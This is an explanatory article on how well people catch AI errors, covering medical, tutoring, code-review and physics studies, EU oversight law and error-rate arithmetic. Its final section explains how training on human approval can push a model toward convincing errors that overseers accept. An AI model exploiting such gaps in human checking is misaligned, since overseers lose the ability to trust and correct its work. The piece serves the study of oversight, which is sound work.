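In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in critically evaluating a chatbot's output. In summer 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations for each case, along with their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the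 cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. Their preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate what happened on the three with errors. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on the three sound cases, its accuracy x on the remaining three follows from

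(90.5 + x)/2 = 76.1

x ≈ 62

By this estimate, wrong advice lowered the share of correct diagnoses from about 90% to 62%. In this study too, nobody worked without AI, so some of the drop comes from losing good advice and some from receiving bad advice. The doctors still did better than people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, who solved only 31.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. That comparison is rough, because the tasks were so different and many people get those puzzles wrong even without a chatbot.

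Doctors in the trial could still be misled by a chatbot's errors after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. The scores were averages from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

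The traffic light seems more promising than a general warning, or than the uncertainty that Li and colleagues' chatbot expressed in every reply, because it can differ between right and wrong answers. The cues also came from models other than the one giving the advice. An AI's own confidence can mislead people, as it did when Rainey's AI gave a wrong verdict with 99.3% confidence. But the researchers themselves had added the errors to ChatGPT's recommendations. Other models may be less likely to catch a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, because they may make the same one.

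None of these doctors were treating a real patient. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes an older study of automated heart readings that had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in 25% of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. The acceptance rate is lower than in many of the student experiments, so training and real stakes may well have helped. It is still high for a mistake that can put a patient on blood thinners unnecessarily.

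*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a computer did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also have looked alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot. The comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

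AI can improve a medical service even if doctors miss some of its errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two people. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced image-reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, which can include ones that readers missed, were no more common with AI. These results are for the AI and radiologists together, so they don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

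The results for mammograms and written cases may differ partly because the AI's output is harder to check in written cases. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily inspect a spot the AI has marked on an image, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis is untested, but it fits the results for students, who caught most errors in short concept questions and far fewer in long physics problems.

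Experts may also lose some skill once they work with AI. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this as an early warning, because the study compared two three-month periods and something else may have changed between them. If the decline is real, overseers may be worse at checking AI a few years into the job than their qualifications at hiring suggest.

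### What happens when people approve every message?

In most of these studies, people used AI as an adviser and made the decision themselves. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in which people had to approve the AI's work before anyone else saw it. The trial ran for seven weeks in five UK secondary schools that use Eedi, an online maths platform. When pupils aged 13 to 15 got a question wrong, some entered a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. One of 17 qualified teachers read each message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it. The researchers asked the teachers to revise a message until they would be happy to send it as their own.

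The tutors passed 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. Most of their edits to the other 926 had little to do with mistakes. About 44% changed the pace of the conversation, for instance by letting a pupil who had found the answer move on, and about 20% changed the tone. Another 34% made the facts or context clearer.

After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited messages again and found five factual errors and no harmful content. In one of the errors, LearnLM had described a pupil's answer as "Certain", and the tutor had changed it to "Impossible". The LearnLM Team and Eedi present this as five errors in 3,617 messages, or 0.1%.

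However, the review covered only the messages that tutors had edited. Any error a tutor missed would be among the 2,691 messages that went out unchanged, and nobody checked those for errors afterwards. The five known errors are therefore all ones that tutors caught. The tutors' false acceptance rate would be zero if there were no other errors and 50% if five more went out unnoticed, and the published figures would be the same in both cases.

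The high approval rate also doesn't show whether tutors review the AI's messages critically. Sánchez warns that doctors who almost never override an AI may be accepting its advice uncritically, or may have an accurate AI. The same applies to tutors who approve three-quarters of an AI's messages.

The tutors probably caught most of the errors, because the conditions were unusually good. Most of them had taught for more than ten years, and the maths was well within their knowledge. The messages were short, and the platform had given LearnLM an explanation of the correct answer and of the pupil's misunderstanding. The pupils also got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who chatted with a human tutor alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

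Few overseers would have such an easy job, and it might not have stayed easy for these tutors. When the researchers asked about LearnLM's most useful feature, 82% of the tutors chose being able to support several pupils at once. Each additional conversation leaves less time to read each message. A school that adopts an AI tutor to save money has a reason to keep giving each tutor more conversations, and it could not tell from the approval rate when the tutors had stopped reading carefully.

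Researchers could fairly easily test how well such a system works. They could ask a second group of teachers to check a random sample of the messages that tutors left unchanged. They could also plant errors in the drafts and count how many the tutors catch, provided someone stops the rest before they reach a pupil.

### What do laws and governments ask of human overseers?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, the design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article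 calls automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI built into regulated products, including most medical devices that use AI, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Overriding the system is the easiest of these demands to meet, if the overseer has the authority and a working control. But the students in the experiments could also reject any answer, and that didn't help them when they hadn't noticed the error.

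People can also be aware of automation bias without avoiding it. Vicente and Matute's participants generally knew the AI made mistakes, and a general warning helped them only a little. The doctors in Pakistan had practised evaluating AI output critically but still did worse when the advice was wrong. A developer could therefore make every overseer aware of automation bias without reducing it much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of naming this bias in the law and call for more research on how people interact with AI.

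There are some malfunctions that no individual overseer could be expected to notice. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't easily tell how badly it performed overall. Finding this out is the hospital's job rather than the individual doctor's, and the hospital can do it by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to its patients.

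Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have verified it separately. Two checks should catch more errors than one, but the advantage is smaller if the same misleading resemblances convince both people.

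*We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the British Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, calls for international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI. One is that AI does what people want "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Another is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. So far this is a political goal and places no duty on any particular overseer.

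The evidence that people can tell when AI is going wrong is fairly encouraging for short answers in a subject they know well, but much less so for long or unfamiliar answers. Burnham is most concerned about AI that could improve itself with little or no human involvement. A person overseeing such a system would probably have to check long and unfamiliar work, with few errors simple enough to confirm by hand.

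Existing safety methods may not make up for this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said these methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Software can still help people notice errors, as the traffic lights helped the doctors. But the overseer also has to judge when to trust that software, and the traffic-light trial didn't test what doctors do when the light is green and the advice is wrong.

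## How many errors get past a human checker, and what changes as models improve?

The number of errors that get past an overseer depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how well the overseer checks. Suppose an AI gets a share e of its answers wrong, and a person accepts a share a of those and rejects a share r of the right ones. Out of all the answers, e × a are then wrong and accepted, and (1 − e)(1 − r) are right and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is wrong:

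odds = e/(1 − e) × a/(1 − r)

The first fraction is the odds of an error before anyone checks, and the second is how much checking changes those odds. If the checker accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 79.8% of its wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of its right ones. If an AI were wrong 5% of the time, checking at those rates would still leave errors in 4.3% of the answers they accepted. The engineering students who judged short solutions for Deutsch and Oca accepted 7.9% of the wrong ones and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. With the same AI, only 0.5% of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

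*EduPanel* (2026) gives a result between these two. Experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and doubted 10% of the correct ratings. The table applies all three pairs of rates to 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong.

| Rates from | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Share of rejected answers that are right |
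|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 40 | 69 | 4.3% | 87% |
| *EduPanel* | 28 | 95 | 3.2% | 81% |
| Deutsch and Oca | 4 | 200 | 0.5% | 81% |

Even for the best checkers in the table, about four in five rejected answers would be correct. If a question has only one right answer, replacing a correct answer with a different one always introduces an error. If Deutsch and Oca's students replaced every answer they rejected, they would fix at most 46 errors and spoil 200 right answers, so accuracy would fall from 95% to 80% or less. At their rates, overriding could improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. At Shaw and Nave's rates, the threshold is about 27%.

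If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, about 96% of the answers that Deutsch and Oca's students rejected would be right. A rejection is therefore more useful as a reason to check again than as a final verdict, especially as models improve. Checking again takes time, but it may be worthwhile where an accepted error could injure someone.

### What happens when errors are rare?

These calculations assume that people would catch the same share of errors from an accurate AI as they did in the experiments. But half of the answers were wrong in both Shaw and Nave's experiment and Deutsch and Oca's survey, and people probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

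People searching for an object in images are more likely to miss it when few of the images contain one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

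In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

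The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% of the healthy cases, compared with 27% in the laboratory), though this difference was not significant. Part of the effect may therefore be that people sensibly need more convincing before they report something rare. But this doesn't seem to explain all of it, because if the radiologists had been as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue as they were in the laboratory (a d′ of about 1.8), and just more reluctant to report it, they would have missed only about 17% of the cancers. This is a rough estimate from a small number of cases, and the clinic differed from the laboratory in other ways.

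More recent researchers have the same concern about AI-assisted screening. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that the unusually high share of cancers in its sample may have made the readers more vigilant, so the rate at which they corrected errors should not be used to estimate the rate in routine screening.

Asking several people to check and taking a majority vote doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of those on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each person is right with probability p, and they judge independently, a majority of three is right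 with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. An organisation could avoid this by looking again whenever any one reviewer objects, at the cost of more false alarms.

Those people were looking for cancer rather than a machine's mistakes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing oversight of AI. In that study, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 simulated missions, with advice from a program that was reliable 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others.

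Overall, the program's reliability had no significant effect on how much wrong advice people rejected. People whose display showed in detail how the program had calculated its scores rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable program and 65% from the more reliable one. People with a simpler display showed no such fall. But the difference between the two displays was not significant, so this is only weak evidence that reliability makes people less careful. Unlike many overseers, participants learned after every mission whether the advice had been right.

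*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises older research in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it was less reliable. Similarly, the students tested by Jones and colleagues were more likely to give up a correct answer if feedback had confirmed the chatbot's earlier answers.

A better model can reduce the number of accepted errors even if people check less carefully. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, Deutsch and Oca's students would accept about four errors in every 1,000 answers. With one that is wrong 1% of the time, they would accept fewer unless their false acceptance rate rose from 8% to more than 39%. The radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory. A similar increase would raise the students' rate to about 20%, and they would accept two errors. But if they stopped checking altogether, they would accept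 all ten of the AI's errors, more than twice as many as with the worse AI. Shaw and Nave's participants already accepted most errors, so their rate had much less room to rise.

Overseers may also do better if they practise on material where errors are more common than in their real work. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the images people had to label showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in test images, and people got feedback on their answers to these. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test images showed one than when a fifth did. An organisation could mix known AI errors into an overseer's work and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. But a chatbot's errors are more varied than cancerous cells, so practising on some of them might be less help in spotting others.

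### When the model is better than the checker

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, can do calculations that few people could check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. Working on its own with web access, the model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

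At first, the researchers thought GPT-6 Astra had made several more mistakes. But when the experts behind those problems looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these, GPT-6 Astra's answers were right. If "several" means at least three, at least three-quarters of the answers the researchers first marked wrong were right.

These experts were better placed to check than most overseers, because they had worked out their own solutions and every problem had a definite answer. They also looked again because their answer and the model's disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, nothing would have prompted a second look. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

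The errors that better models still make may also be harder to spot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems, and Chandra and colleagues describe its errors as subtle. In one case, it used starting values from a related published paper instead of those in the question. Weaker models made some errors that would have been obvious to an expert, such as applying formulas for five-dimensional spacetime unchanged to a four-dimensional problem. The experts in the *EduPanel* study caught 55% of errors of four points, but only 29% of errors of two points. So the false acceptance rate could rise as models improve, even if people check as carefully as before.

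One possible response is to ask people only about the answers the AI is unsure of, which would make errors common again among the answers they see. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When the model was wrong, people who saw its output still adopted its answer more than half the time. Selecting uncertain cases can help an overseer decide which answers to check, but she may still be unable to see what is wrong with them.

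People can also check an AI's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that produced no warning. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that didn't reveal the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

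### When there is more to check

AI can also produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its code output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many code changes per month as in early 2025. The company also had more developers, so its total had grown 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

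| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 changes went without human review. By April 2026, the company was producing 310 changes in the time it had once taken to produce 100, and about 99 of those 310 went without human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully before approving them, and the automated reviewers may have caught errors that people would have missed.

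The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers made more changes overall, so the number of faulty changes still grew. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold.

Reverts also capture only some of the errors. They miss those that nobody has found yet and those that developers fixed with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than changes as a whole, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old code or new AI-written code. Reverts are also weak evidence of how hard the code will be to maintain in a few years. The false acceptance rate of the company's reviewers is therefore unknown, and it could have risen without any change in the share of reverts.

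*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from early 2024. Comments also fell on changes with no detectable AI involvement, though developers may have used AI for some of these without leaving a trace.

### Where a program can do the checking

For some kinds of work, a program can replace the human checker. Chandra and colleagues mention several important open problems in mathematics that AI agents have recently solved, including the "dying percolation conjecture". It concerns an endless grid in which each link is open with the same probability, independently of the others. Above a critical probability, the open links form an infinite connected network, and the conjecture says that no such network exists at exactly the critical probability. The proof has a version in Lean,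 a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to follow the whole argument to know whether it is valid.

People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they meant, because Lean would accept a valid proof of a wrongly stated theorem. But the statement and the definitions behind it are usually far shorter than the proof, so a person can check them carefully.

Other subjects need more preparation before a program can check the answers. Chandra and colleagues turned their physics problems into questions with numerical answers because the same formula can take many equivalent forms. One problem asked how fast axions, a hypothetical particle, would turn into light inside a solid, and the researchers added specific values for the axion's mass and speed, among other things. Even then, they found after the final runs that they had not fully specified the conventions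 in two questions, and they had to allow for more than one choice of convention.

A program of this kind can check a calculation but not whether the calculation was worth doing. Physicists first have to choose a question and turn it into something they can calculate. Chandra and colleagues say that when they asked AI agents for new problems, the agents concentrated on details a person might find uninteresting. Much other work also can't be fully checked by a program. A program can test whether code gives the expected output, but not whether the code's users needed something else. It also can't settle whether a diagnosis fits a patient with unusual symptoms, whether a message will help a confused pupil, or whether an essay is fair to the other side.

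### When approval trains the model

Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for answers that people approve of, which means rewarding it for every error that someone accepts. At Shaw and Nave's rates, people would approve about 80% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones, so the model would gain little by being right. At Deutsch and Oca's rates, people would approve 8% of wrong answers and 79% of right ones, which would give the model a much stronger incentive to be right.

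These averages don't show that people catch some kinds of errors more often than others. Training would discourage the mistakes people usually catch much more than the ones they usually accept. The remaining errors would tend to be convincing, so the false acceptance rate would rise even if people checked just as carefully. False rejections also teach the model to avoid correct answers that people find hard to believe.

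Epping and colleagues saw a simpler version of this problem when they trained image-recognition models on people's labels for blood cells. Correcting the labels for people's bias made the models better at detecting the rare cancerous cells. The researchers could correct the labels because they knew the right answer for some of the images. Chatbot developers can do something similar by rewarding answers that a program has verified, or by having experts recheck a sample of the answers that people approved. Neither method helps much with errors that the program can't test for and the experts also miss.
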